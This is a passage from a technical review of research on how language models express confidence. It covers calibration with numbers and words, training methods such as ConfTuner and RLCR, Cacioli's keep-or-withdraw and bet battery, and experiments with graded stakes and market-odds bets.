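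The ratio also fell, from 0.92 to 0.69, but the fixed cut may again be partly responsible. On the 60–100 scale, 95 is 0.875 of the way up, so if a model kept writing 95, none of its answers would count as high-confidence any longer. The increase in ECE does not depend on the cut, so it is better evidence that the models ignored the new limits.

Models still favored round numbers on scales with unusual limits, though less strongly. On a scale from 3 to 38, only seven of the 36 numbers are multiples of five, but they made up 58% to 68% of the reports. The models also went outside the allowed range more often, with clear violations ranging from 9% of reports for GPT-5.2 to 21% for Qwen3-30B. Even changing the limit from 100 to 97 slightly lowered the ratio for every model, which Dai and Wang take as a sign that models treat 100 as a special value.

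These results also matter for graded stakes. If a model stakes 50 or 100 because those numbers are common, a formula that converts stakes into credences will produce false differences in confidence.

### Wording, context and whose answer it is

A model's confidence in an answer can also change with the rest of the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open-weight chat models a question from MMLU and one of its four options. The option appeared as the model's own earlier reply in one version and in the user's message in the other. They then asked the model how likely the option was to be correct, and repeated this for all four options.

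The models' confidence was higher when the answer seemed to be their own, by an average of 18 points with percentages and 27 points with words. P(True), the probability of judging the answer true, rose by 16 points. The effect varied greatly between models. With percentages, it was 35 points for Qwen3-30B and under two points for Llama 3.1 70B.

Most of the extra confidence was misplaced, since three of every four options were wrong. Calibration improved without any training when the prompt presented the answer as the user's, so Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend asking about a model's answers this way.

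In experiments with wagers, a bet on an answer already given usually follows the model's own reply, which is where the models in that study were most overconfident. To compare bets with percentages fairly, an experimenter would therefore need to attribute the answer to the same speaker in both formats.

In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested how the text before an answer affects comparisons between its reported confidence and its token probability. They kept each answer, its reported confidence and its correctness the same, and changed only the preceding text when measuring token probability. They did this for all 20 combinations of five models and four datasets.

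Token probability had an average AUROC of 0.57 when the preceding text was just the question, and 0.76 when it was the original prompt, which asked for a guess and a probability. Reported confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 in both cases, so it looked better than token probability in the first case and worse in the second. In eight of the 20 combinations, changing the preceding text clearly reversed which measure was better. Most of the difference came from the instructions in the prompt. Studies that disagree about whether to trust reported confidence or token probability may therefore have measured token probability after different preceding text.

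Kim and Kang also asked models to rate answers without saying who wrote them. The models' confidence in a correct answer changed with how it was written, and their confidence differed little between correct answers and plausible wrong ones.

#### Confidence in the question or in the answer

Numbers like these could depend mostly on how hard the question is and only a little on the answer the model gave. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulation to show that the standard measures would not reveal this. The simulation gave each of 100,000 questions a difficulty between 0 and 1, then drew ten right or wrong answers per question according to that difficulty. An imaginary model reported the chance of success on each question as its confidence, whichever answer it had given. Its ECE was 0.01 and its AUROC was 0.83, but its confidence would be useless for choosing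 between two different answers to the same question.

Xia and colleagues therefore propose three further tests. Confidence should stay the same when the prompt changes but its meaning doesn't, and when the answer is reworded. It should change when the answer means something different. They tried 10 ways of measuring confidence, including asking the model for a number, on 11 models. Most methods passed the first two tests but barely reacted to a change in the answer's meaning.

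Stability under rewording is weak evidence that a model's confidence reports are informative, since a model that always wrote 95 would be perfectly stable. A useful check for wagers would be to offer the model a bet on a wrong answer in place of its own and see whether it lowers its stake.

### Words instead of numbers

Verbal scales avoid models' tendency to choose round numbers, but researchers have to assign a number to each word. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave evenly spaced values to seven labels from "very low" to "very high", so that "high" became 0.83 and "very high" became 1.

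The number a researcher assigns to "high" can make a model look well or badly calibrated. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time and always chooses "high". If the researcher converts "high" to 0.83, the model's ECE is 0.08. If the model expressed the same confidence by writing 95%, its ECE would be 0.20.

This may explain part of the advantage words had in their experiment. Words had a lower ECE than percentages in five of the six chat models. The largest difference was for Gemma 3 27B, which had an ECE of 0.46 with words and 0.68 with percentages. Both values are very poor because the models had to rate every option and often expressed high confidence in wrong ones.

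AUROC gives a fairer comparison because it needs no such conversion. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested three small models with percentages and with the labels "high", "medium" and "low", both before and after training the models to give better percentages. The table shows the average AUROC over five datasets.

| Model | Before training, numbers | Before training, words | After training, numbers | After training, words |
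|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

Numbers did at least as well as words in every case, though the gap was often only two points. When Qwen3-8B was trained separately on each format, three words also ranked answers less well than any of the numeric scales. But these experiments compare three words with at least ten numbers, so they can't show whether the loss comes from using words or from having so few of them. Earlier, Lin and colleagues found little difference between the two formats in GPT-3.

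Freely chosen phrases may keep more information than phrases picked from a short list. Li and colleagues asked the untrained Llama model to express its uncertainty in its own words and had GPT-4o convert its answer into a percentage. This gave an average AUROC of 0.62 and an ECE of 0.19, compared with 0.59 and 0.28 when Llama wrote the percentage itself. The improvement may come partly from GPT-4o's ability to interpret the wording, since it is a much stronger model than Llama.

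### Training models to report confidence

Prompts can change how a model uses a scale, but training can change what the numbers mean. ConfTuner, the method developed by Li and colleagues, uses the Brier score for this purpose. After the model answers, the method looks at the probability *q* that the model gives to each possible report from 0 to 100. It then calculates the Brier penalty that the model would receive on average:

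$$\text{loss} = \sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Suppose the answer is wrong, so *y* is 0, and the model has a 90% chance of writing 99 and a 10% chance of writing 5. The loss is 0.88. If the chances were reversed, the loss would be 0.10, so training shifts probability from 99 to 5. Over many questions, the loss is smallest when the model always writes the number closest to its actual chance of being right.

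Li and colleagues trained each model on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining several facts. This took about four minutes on four graphics processors. Average ECE on the five test sets fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama, from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen and from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral, and AUROC rose as well (see the table above). AUROC also improved when the models expressed confidence in words, which the training had not used, so they seem to have learned more than just to write lower numbers.

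#### Why reinforcement learning leaves reports clustered

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn high rewards. A method called RLCR rewards both accuracy and calibration. With *c* as the reported confidence, the reward is

$$R = y-(c-y)^2$$

A correct answer reported with 60% confidence earns 0.84 points, and a wrong one loses 0.36. A model that reports its true credence *p* earns *p*² points on average. Deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting 0% confidence would earn nothing, so this rule avoids the incentive to do so that some other scoring rules create.

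The difficulty is that a model can learn only from reports it tries. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three models gave confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses before training, and that they were highly confident even when wrong. The work shows that the pressure to make a particular report *i* more common is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-\bar{u})$$

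where π*ᵢ* is how often the model gives that report, *uᵢ* is the average reward for it and *ū* is the average over all reports.

Suppose the model has a 50% chance of being right and writes either 95% or 50%. Writing 50% is much better, with an average Brier penalty of 0.25 instead of 0.45. If the model writes 50% only 2% of the time, the training pressure towards it is 0.004. If it wrote each number half the time, the pressure would be 0.051, about 13 times as strong. The model therefore learns slowest when its reports are most concentrated on a bad value. ConfTuner's loss leads to the same formula, but ConfTuner can calculate the effect of every possible report before the model writes it.

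This helps explain why calibration can improve without discrimination improving. While Qwen3-8B trained with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. The model mostly moved its reports between a few common values, which can bring average confidence closer to average accuracy without helping to identify errors. After training, its accuracy was 39.1 points lower on one set of mathematics problems than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

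The results on the full set of benchmarks are less discouraging, because reinforcement learning for calibration usually didn't damage discrimination. On mathematics, RLCR raised AUROC from the original model's 0.72 to 0.82 and lowered ECE from 0.34 to 0.14. Three other methods also improved both measures. Only C3RL lowered ECE, to 0.28, while making discrimination worse, with an AUROC of 0.68.

The researchers' remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on a wider range of confidence reports before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each training question 50 times, and the target confidence for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on that question and either 100% if the response is correct or 0% if it is wrong. If the model gets 30 of the 50 right, the target is 80% for the correct responses and 30% for the wrong ones, so the average target still matches the 60%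 success rate. The researchers then select equal numbers of examples for each target, because otherwise 61% of the targets would be exactly 0% or 100%. The model learns from the confidence targets of all the selected responses but from the reasoning of only the correct ones, so it isn't trained to make mistakes.

On questions outside mathematics, this preparation alone lowered ECE from 0.47 to 0.25 but also lowered AUROC from 0.66 to 0.61, which was the weakness the researchers wanted to avoid. When reinforcement learning followed, average ECE and AUROC were better than with reinforcement learning alone for all five methods, both in mathematics and elsewhere. With RLCR, for example, adding the preparation lowered ECE outside mathematics from 0.31 to 0.18 but raised AUROC only from 0.69 to 0.71.

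## Do models' yes-or-no bets track accuracy?

A model making yes-or-no bets can't give a confidence of 95 for almost every answer, but it can still bet on every answer or on none. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, tested whether 20 models do this.

### Keep or withdraw, bet or don't

The battery has 524 questions in six tasks. In the first five tasks, the model chooses between two options. It then says whether it would KEEP or WITHDRAW the answer, and whether it would BET or NO_BET that the answer is correct. The KEEP or WITHDRAW choice comes from memory research in which people answer questions and then decide which answers to hand in.

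| Task | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | 98 | A "fep" is a yellow, bumpy star. Which is more likely to be another fep, an orange, fuzzy star or a yellow, bumpy circle? |
| Calibration | 90 | Is it true that light travels at about 3 × 10⁸ metres per second? |
| Social understanding | 116 | All 30 students passed. Is "some students passed" technically true, or false? |
| Attention | 60 | Which reading of an ambiguous passage is right, after context that suggests one of them? |
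| Executive function | 88 | Which is larger, 0.000999 or 0.00100? |
| Asking for help | 72 | What is the formula for water? First choose whether to answer, take a hint or decline. |

Cacioli's main measure is the *withdraw delta*, which compares how often a model withdraws wrong answers and right ones:

$$\Delta_{\text{withdraw}} = P(\text{WITHDRAW}\mid\text{wrong}) - P(\text{WITHDRAW}\mid\text{right})$$

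A *bet delta* is the same measure with NO_BET in place of WITHDRAW. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. It withdraws 12 of its 20 wrong answers (60%) and 8 of its 80 right ones (10%), so its withdraw delta is +50 points. If it declines to bet on 14 of the wrong answers (70%) and 24 of the right ones (30%), its bet delta is +40 points.

The withdraw delta equals the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so it is zero for a model that keeps everything or withdraws everything. It converts directly into the AUROC of a single yes-or-no question. In the example, the AUROC is 0.75 for the withdrawals and 0.70 for the bets.

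### Three patterns and a correction

Cacioli describes three patterns. Five models kept at least 95% of their answers: Gemini 3 Flash, 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro, and the reasoning version of Alibaba's Qwen3 80B. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 91% to 99% of its answers in each of the first five tasks, although nearly all were right. Eight models were selective, with average withdraw deltas of at least +15 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest, at +39.4, followed by Claude Haiku 4.5 at +31.6. The other six models fit none of the patterns overall. The boundaries are fairly arbitrary, since moving them by five points relabels nine or ten models.

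Follow-up papers on the same data made R1 look much stranger than it was. Cacioli (2026) reported in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* that only 11% of the answers in R1's most confident tenth were right. A model with that result would be betting on its mistakes and withdrawing its correct answers.

Cacioli (2026) withdrew this result in *Screen Before You Interpret*. R1 had declined to answer 71 of the 72 questions in the sixth task. The test software recorded KEEP and BET by default when a model declined, and the scoring counted each missing answer as wrong. Without those records, about 98% of R1's most confident answers were right.

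The published counts had also been a warning sign. The original table for R1 listed 77 answers that it kept and bet on and 171 that it withdrew and bet on, with zeros for the two combinations without a bet. These add up to only 248 of the 524 questions. The corrected table covers the 452 questions in the first five tasks, and its total is right:

| DeepSeek-R1 | BET | NO_BET |
|---|---|---|
| KEEP | 6 | 18 |
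| WITHDRAW | 171 | 257 |

The next table gives corrected results for six of the models on the same 452 questions. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong ones withdrawn | Right ones withdrawn | Withdraw delta | Accuracy of kept answers | Accuracy of withdrawn answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47 | 59.6% | 19.3% | +40.3 | 95% | 74% |
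| GPT-5.4 | 28 | 39.3% | 12.5% | +26.8 | 96% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 28.1% | 3.3% | +24.8 | 95% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 10.0% | 0% | +10.0 | 94% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 | 100% | 94.6% | +5.4 | 100% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24 | 4.2% | 4.0% | +0.2 | 95% | 94% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both nearly always kept their answers, but the answers they withdrew differed greatly in accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro withdrew only three answers, all of them wrong. Gemini 3.1 Pro withdrew 18, of which 17 were right, so its withdrawals did not help find errors.

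A high keep rate is weak evidence of a bad habit, because a model that was right 95% of the time and could identify all its mistakes would also keep 95% of its answers.

#### Too few mistakes to judge

Cacioli uses a check inspired by personality questionnaires, where testers look for people who answer "true" to everything before interpreting their scores. A model's replies are *invalid* if it clearly keeps at least 95% of its wrong answers, withdraws at least half of its right ones, or withdraws right answers more often than wrong ones. They are *valid* only if it withdraws wrong answers detectably more often than right ones. Everything in between is *indeterminate*.

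Fifteen models were valid, and four were indeterminate: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 nano and the reasoning version of Qwen3 80B. Only R1 was invalid, because it withdrew so many right answers. Three or four models had counted as invalid in the first version of the analysis.

A model's replies may still carry information when its result is indeterminate. The check can classify a model that kept all its wrong answers as invalid for that reason only if the model made at least 35 mistakes, and ten of the 20 models made fewer. When Cacioli repeated the check on random halves of the questions, only six models got the same verdict at least 90% of the time. Cacioli also set some of the rules after seeing these data, so the verdicts need testing on new questions.

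### Why Sonnet came first

Claude Sonnet 4.6's +39.4 is an unweighted average over five tasks. Its delta on the executive function task was +93.0, but it got only two of the 88 questions wrong. That delta is consistent with Sonnet withdrawing both wrong answers and six of the 86 right ones. Its average over the other four tasks is +26.0.

If all 452 questions count equally, Sonnet falls to fifth place with a delta of +24.8, and Haiku comes first with +40.3. Even that order is uncertain because their 95% intervals overlap, running from 12 to 42 points for Sonnet and from 26 to 54 for Haiku.

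Across the models, the correlation between accuracy and average withdraw delta was 0.16, which suggests that the two are unrelated, though Cacioli concludes that the ranking by accuracy is largely the reverse of the ranking by delta. Haiku, for instance, was 13th for accuracy and second for delta, while GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu, was first for accuracy and ninth for delta. Both rankings exclude R1. In *MetaLoop*, a set of seven tasks for 12 models and 460 people, Petrova, Burden and Wynne also found that accuracy did not predict how well models monitored themselves, and that the accurate models often approved their own errors.

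### Six trick questions

The learning task included six questions designed to mislead. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six wrong, and they kept and bet on all 102 of those wrong answers.

If the records are accurate, this is the battery's clearest evidence that bets can fail completely. A model that guessed between two options would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six wrong, so the models must have shared a mistaken way of reasoning. Neither a yes-or-no bet nor a percentage can reveal an error that the model has no reason to suspect.

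But a fault in the records could produce the same pattern. Of the 142 missing answers Cacioli identified, 139 were logged as KEEP and BET. The public data for the first five tasks do not include the text of the models' replies, so readers cannot use them to check whether the 102 answers were real or correctly scored. Cacioli acknowledges that default values could have affected these tasks too.

The six questions also affect the other results, because accurate models make few mistakes. GPT-5.4 got all six wrong, out of 28 wrong answers in total, and leaving these questions out would raise its withdraw delta from +26.8 to +37.5. GLM-5's only mistakes in the learning task were on these questions, and its delta would rise from +19.3 to +27.9.

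### What the bet adds to the withdrawal

The BET question adds information only if it doesn't measure exactly the same thing as KEEP. Cacioli combines the two by giving an answer three points if the model keeps it and bets on it, two if it keeps it without betting, one if it withdraws it but still bets, and zero if it withdraws it without betting.

For the 15 valid models, the withdrawals alone imply an average AUROC of 0.60, compared with 0.64 for the combined score, so the bets added a little information. For the four indeterminate models, both averages round to 0.53. Accepting only the half of Sonnet's answers with the most confidence, as measured by the combined score, would raise accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, accuracy would rise only from 94.7% to 95.0%.

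Cacioli also calculates how often models bet on wrong answers. Models that kept more of their wrong answers tended to bet on more of them (a correlation of 0.70), but a model's two rates could differ widely. DeepSeek V3.2, the non-reasoning model in the comparison with R1, kept 82% of its 51 wrong answers but bet on only 27%. For V3.2, betting seems to have required more confidence than keeping an answer.

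R1 seems to have required more confidence to keep an answer than to bet on it, since it kept 24 answers but bet on 177. This could be sensible. If a model thought that keeping an answer required 95% confidence and betting required only 50%, it could withdraw an answer it held with 90% confidence and still bet on it. But with those thresholds it should never keep an answer without betting on it, which R1 did 18 times.

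R1 bet on 40% of the answers it withdrew and only 25% of those it kept. Two fixed thresholds applied to a single credence cannot produce both bets on withdrawn answers and refusals to bet on kept ones. Either R1's thresholds or credences varied, or its replies reflected something else. R1 also bet on five of its six wrong answers but only 39% of its right ones, a bet delta of about −45 points. This difference is statistically significant, but it depends on only six wrong answers.

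Contradictions of this kind were rare in most other models. Google's small Gemma 3 1B both withdrew and bet on 17% of its right answers, but the next highest figure was 3%, for GPT-5.4 nano.

Cacioli suggests that R1's long reasoning raises enough doubts to make it withdraw answers as a general policy. But the reasoning version of Qwen3 80B kept 96% of its wrong answers, compared with 73% for the version without reasoning. Reasoning may have contributed to both results, but we can't establish its effect from two pairs of models that changed in opposite directions.

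### What the models thought they were betting

The example prompts do not specify what a model wins or loses by betting, or what happens to an answer it withdraws, so each model has to supply its own threshold.

If a model assumes even odds, betting on everything may be a sensible reply, as it was for people in the earlier two-option experiments.

The accuracy of the withdrawn answers gives some idea of how confident each model had to be to keep an answer. Haiku was right on 74% of the answers it withdrew, so if it was well calibrated, its threshold must have been above 0.74. By the same reasoning, the threshold was above 0.61 for Sonnet, 0.83 for GPT-5.4 and 0.98 for R1. These are only lower limits, and an underconfident model could withdraw the same answers with a lower threshold. But they show how hard it is to compare deltas between models, since part of the difference could come from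 how each model interpreted WITHDRAW.

#### The task with payoffs

The sixth task does have a scoring rule. A right answer earns full credit, a hint reduces the credit to half, declining earns a quarter, and a wrong answer earns nothing. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 answered 98.6% of these questions directly. Cacioli takes this as a sign that they can recognise their errors afterwards but do not adjust their strategy beforehand.

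A simpler explanation may be that the payoffs favor answering directly. A model with credence *p* in its answer earns *p* on average by answering directly. Taking a hint earns at most 0.5, even if the hint guarantees a right answer, and declining earns 0.25. A model should therefore answer directly whenever its credence is above 0.5, which means almost always for questions as easy as the formula for water. Haiku took hints on 13.9% of the questions, which could show either better judgment or unnecessary caution.

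The marking in this task was too unreliable to show whether the models' bets tracked accuracy. The software compared the models' text with a key, and at least 83 of the 168 answers it marked wrong were right but written differently from the key, such as (1 + √5)/2 for the golden ratio. Cacioli therefore excluded the task from the main corrected analysis.

#### One question can change the next

Each model chose between KEEP and WITHDRAW and between BET and NO_BET for the same answer, so one choice could have influenced the other. A model that has just written WITHDRAW might write NO_BET to be consistent. Cacioli also asked each model each question only once, so the data can't show how often a model would change its reply if asked again.

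Whether a model keeps an answer can depend more on the prompt than on the answer. An earlier paper, *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), tested whether older models, including GPT-4o, would keep their answers to questions about causes when asked to reconsider. One model kept only 13% of its answers after a simple request to reconsider, but 98% when the request followed a question about its confidence. For two others, the share rose from 83% to 98% and from 39% to 65%.

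Those models also stated the odds at which they would bet on their answers. For every model except Mistral's, the odds were related to whether the model kept its answer after the simple request. But only GPT-4o's odds were significantly related to accuracy or to its confidence on a 0-to-100 scale. Agreement between a model's bets and its decisions to keep answers therefore does not show that either tracks accuracy.

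### Bets and percentages from the same models

In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models, including the same 20, a different set of up to 1,500 four-choice questions from MMLU and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Across the 20 models in both experiments, the rank correlation between the AUROC of these ratings and the AUROC of the combined KEEP and BET replies was 0.00.

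Some models did much better in one format than in the other. The percentages from R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the reasoning version of Qwen3 80B had AUROCs of 0.77, 0.77 and 0.75, but the withdrawals of all three were nearly useless. The 1B, 12B and 27B versions of Google's Gemma 3 all passed the check on their withdrawals, but their percentages had AUROCs of only 0.50, 0.51 and 0.57.

With Gemma 3 1B, for example, a yes-or-no question identified wrong answers better than a percentage did. The model reported 100% confidence on 96% of the MMLU questions, so its percentages gave almost no information about which answers were wrong. In the battery, it withdrew 41% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones, which is a small difference.

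These results do not prove that the format causes the difference, because the questions differ too. The battery uses two-option questions about invented words, social understanding and number comparisons, while MMLU mostly tests academic knowledge. Measurement error could also hide a relationship. The AUROC of the percentages was fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.88 between two sets of MMLU questions, but nobody has repeated the battery. If its results are mostly noise for models that make few mistakes, they cannot correlate strongly with any other measure.

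#### Turning the percentages into bets

The percentages suggest one reason a model might bet on everything. The typical model reported at least 90% confidence on 91% of the questions. Cacioli converted the percentages into yes-or-no replies by counting every report at or above a cut-off as high confidence, then applied the same check. With a cut-off of 50%, the replies of 24 of the 33 models were invalid because the models expressed high confidence in nearly all their wrong answers. With cut-offs between 90% and 95%, the replies of 28 or 29 models were valid.

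A model that followed its own percentages would therefore bet on almost every answer at even odds. To get useful bets from it, the experimenter would have to set payoffs that put the confidence threshold for betting near the top of the scale, for example by making a lost bet cost nine times what a won bet earns. The battery's prompts don't set a threshold, so they can't show whether Gemini would bet more selectively under such payoffs.

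The check is also a low standard, because it tests only whether high confidence is more common for right answers than for wrong ones, not whether the difference is large enough to be useful. With a cut-off of 95, Gemma 3 12B's percentages were valid even though their AUROC was 0.51.

#### A comparison within the calibration task

The battery's calibration task comes closer to a direct comparison, because models rate their confidence from 1 to 5 before deciding whether to keep and bet on the same answer. Cacioli uses the ratings to score the task but does not compare them with the bets question by question. The task's companion paper, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026), analyses the token probabilities of three small models and includes no bets.

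Such a comparison would keep the question and answer the same, although the rating could still influence the later bet. It would also need more questions, because the published scores imply that Sonnet made only about seven mistakes in this task. Changing its bet on one wrong answer would therefore move its bet delta by about 14 points.

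## Graded stakes and bets at market odds

A model that chooses the size of its bet could show finer differences in confidence than one that can only bet or decline. But its stake can also depend on the bankroll, the price of the bet and the other bets on offer, so researchers have to separate these influences from confidence.

### A pilot with imaginary coins

In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, models bet on other models' answers rather than their own. Grok 4, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max forecast whether six other models would correctly answer 100 mathematics and logic questions. They saw each question and a short description of each model, but not its name. Each run had four rounds of 25 questions. A forecaster made 150 predictions per round and learned the results before the next round began.

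In nine runs, the forecasters only predicted "yes" or "no". In nine others, they also staked between 1 and 100,000 coins on each prediction at even odds, aiming to make their bankroll as large as possible. Accuracy was 81.5% with stakes and 79.1% without, a difference that could be due to chance with so few runs (p = .089).

Predictions with larger stakes were more often right:

| Stake (coins) | Bets | Correct |
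|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Only two of the 170 largest bets lost, and the paper concludes that stakes make a model's confidence visible. But the largest bets were just 3% of the total, and across all four groups the stakes separated right predictions from wrong ones only modestly, with an AUROC of about 0.62.

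#### Bankrolls, rounds and strong models

Part of the pattern may come from bankroll growth. The next table shows how much a forecaster would have staked on each prediction if it had divided the average bankroll equally among all 150.

| Round | Average bankroll at start | Equal stake | Accuracy with stakes | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 million | 7,000 | 75.3% | 79.4% |
| 2 | 1.5 million | 10,000 | 79.1% | 74.7% |
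| 3 | 2.6 million | 17,000 | 84.4% | 80.0% |
| 4 | 4.3 million | 29,000 | 87.2% | 82.3% |

Such a forecaster would have made its smaller bets in the first two rounds, when 77% of predictions were right, and its larger bets in the last two, when 86% were right. This nine-point gap is about two thirds of the actual difference between the two middle groups of stakes, and it would appear even if the forecaster had no information about which predictions were safest.

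The smallest stakes are also hard to interpret because they include the first round of one run, in which Qwen staked a single coin on all 150 predictions and got 70% of them right. Without those bets, the accuracy of the group with the smallest stakes rises to 74.8%, barely below the next group's 76.0%.

Profits from the first round are a better test, because every run started with one million coins and could not stake more than that. Qwen finished the first round of another run with 2.0 million. Only 77% of its predictions were right, but to double its money it must have won almost every coin it staked, so its stakes clearly favoured the correct predictions. Grok finished the first round of its first run with 1.5 million, about what it would have had if it had staked the same amount on every prediction, so its profit is no evidence that its stakes favoured the correct ones.

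Large stakes may also have reflected which model the forecaster was betting on. Four of the six models answered at least 90% of the questions correctly, while the other two answered 22% and 38% correctly. Always predicting success for the four strong models and failure for the two weak ones would have been right 86% of the time, which is higher than the average forecasting accuracy with or without stakes. In six of the nine runs with stakes, the forecaster predicted that all four strong models would answer every question correctly.

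The strong models were right 94% of the time, so the 98.8% for the largest bets suggests that forecasters also recognised some of the easier questions. The forecasters were judging a question and another model's ability, so their bets don't show that a model would stake more on its own correct answers than on its own mistakes.

#### Why a stake gives a rank and not a probability

To maximize its expected winnings in round one, a forecaster would have staked the maximum on its nine safest predictions, 99,860 coins on the tenth and one coin on each of the other 140. These stakes would have identified the ten safest predictions but revealed almost nothing about the rest. A prediction with a credence of 98% would have received one coin if ten others were at 99%.

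The models spread their money more widely than this policy would. With the average bankrolls in the table, it would have produced more than 800 bets at or near the maximum across the nine runs, but only 170 bets reached even 40,000 coins.

Readers also can't calculate a probability from a stake when the bettor spreads the money over many predictions. At even odds, the Kelly rule would stake 88% of the bankroll on a single prediction with a credence of 94%, but a bettor can't stake 88% on each of 100 such predictions at once. Each stake has to be smaller to leave money for the others, so the same credence can lead to different stakes in different sets of questions.

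None of the runs included a request for a probability, so the pilot cannot show whether stakes are more or less informative than percentages. It compares stakes only with "yes" and "no", which do not express degrees of confidence.

A running balance can also make a model change its stake when it has no reason to change its credence. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) had six models play a slot machine with a 30% chance of winning on every round. When models chose their own stakes, the share of their balance that they bet rose by an average of 58% after a loss. With a fixed stake, it rose by 10% because the balance had shrunk. In a separate investment game, prompts that encouraged models to set their own profit goals raised the bankruptcy rate from about 19% to 36%. Forecasters in the coin pilot also saw their balance after every round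 and were told to increase it.

### Betting against a crowd's forecast

At market odds, the better side of a bet depends on its price as well as on credence. If a market gives an event an 80% chance, a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens costs 80 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't costs 20 cents. Someone with a credence of 70% should buy the second ticket, although they expect the event to happen. For a side with price *m* and credence *p*, the Kelly stake as a fraction of capital is

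$$f = \frac{p-m}{1-m}$$

which in this example is 12.5%. At a price of 0.5 it gives the even-odds rule, 2*p* − 1.

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, used this kind of bet to test whether seven models act on the confidence they report. They first used a fair coin to check that the models could do the calculation. The market priced heads at 25% or 75%, and the model had $100 to bet. The best bet on the underpriced side is all $100 if the goal is to maximise expected money (linear utility), but $33 with logarithmic utility.

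GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash bet exactly the right amount every time. GPT-4o mini and Mistral Small were perfect with linear utility but $8 to $21 off with logarithmic utility. Llama 3.1 8B chose the right side but was $33 to $50 off, and Gemma 2 9B chose the wrong side in two of the four cases. The coin-toss prompt incorrectly gave the Kelly stake for a credence of 85% in "No", at a price of 75%, as $13.30 instead of $40.

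The main experiment used 366 questions about future events from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. Pal and colleagues first measured each model's credence without mentioning odds, either by asking for a probability or by reading the token probabilities of "T" and "F". In a separate prompt, they gave the model the Metaculus probability as a market price and asked it to bet.

With logarithmic utility, most models placed bets that were further, on average, from the best bets for their earlier credences than if they had bet nothing. They would also have been closer if they had bet as though every event had a 50% chance. Both results held for both measures of credence.

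The distance is less meaningful with linear utility, because the best bet jumps from $100 on one side to $100 on the other as credence crosses the market price. If the price is 45%, a model whose credence shifts from 46% to 44% between the two prompts gets the largest possible error. Pal and colleagues also checked whether models chose the right side. No model chose it more than 79% of the time under any combination of utility and credence measure, and the GPT models chose the wrong side more often than the right one.

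For the coin toss, Pal and colleagues defined the right side as the side of the best bet. They describe the Metaculus errors as bets "against the side in which they believe". If they counted the side the model considered more likely as the one it believed in, some sensible bets would look like contradictions, such as betting against an event the model thinks is 70% likely when the market price is 80%.

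#### Did the odds change the models' minds?

Someone who learns that at least 100 forecasters collectively disagree with them has good reason to reconsider. A bet that contradicts an earlier credence could therefore be consistent with a revised one.

Updating partway towards the market price can explain why a model bets less, but not why it bets on the other side. A model with a credence of 60% that sees a market price of 30% should stake 43% of its capital on "Yes". If it moves halfway towards the market, to 45%, it should still stake 21% on "Yes". It should bet on "No" only if its credence falls below 30%.

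A model that fully adopted the market price would have no reason to prefer either side of the bet. But Pal and colleagues required the models to bet, so such a model would have to choose a side arbitrarily, and its choice could match the side its original credence favored only about half the time.

To guard against this, Pal and colleagues told the models that the market was inefficient and might not reflect the true odds, and asked them to form their own estimate before comparing it with the price. They also found that the sides the models chose under the two utilities were about 90% correlated, so the choices were not random.

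That correlation does not rule out complete deference, because a model that defers completely could still break ties the same way each time. It might always choose "Yes", for example, which was the side chosen in the only worked example in the Metaculus prompt. Ruling this out requires a record of the model's credence after it has seen the odds. Pal and colleagues asked the models for this estimate but did not report the results. Without them, the experiment shows that credence measured before the models see the odds predicts their bets poorly, but it does not show that models bet against what they believe at the time.

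The experiment also doesn't show whether the first credence or the bet was closer to the truth, because Pal and colleagues compared the bets with the models' own forecasts, not with outcomes. They measured calibration on a separate set of 127 resolved questions. Across the seven models, better calibration was not reliably associated with better bets, with rank correlations from −0.46 to 0.25.

### Probabilities and stakes in the same reply

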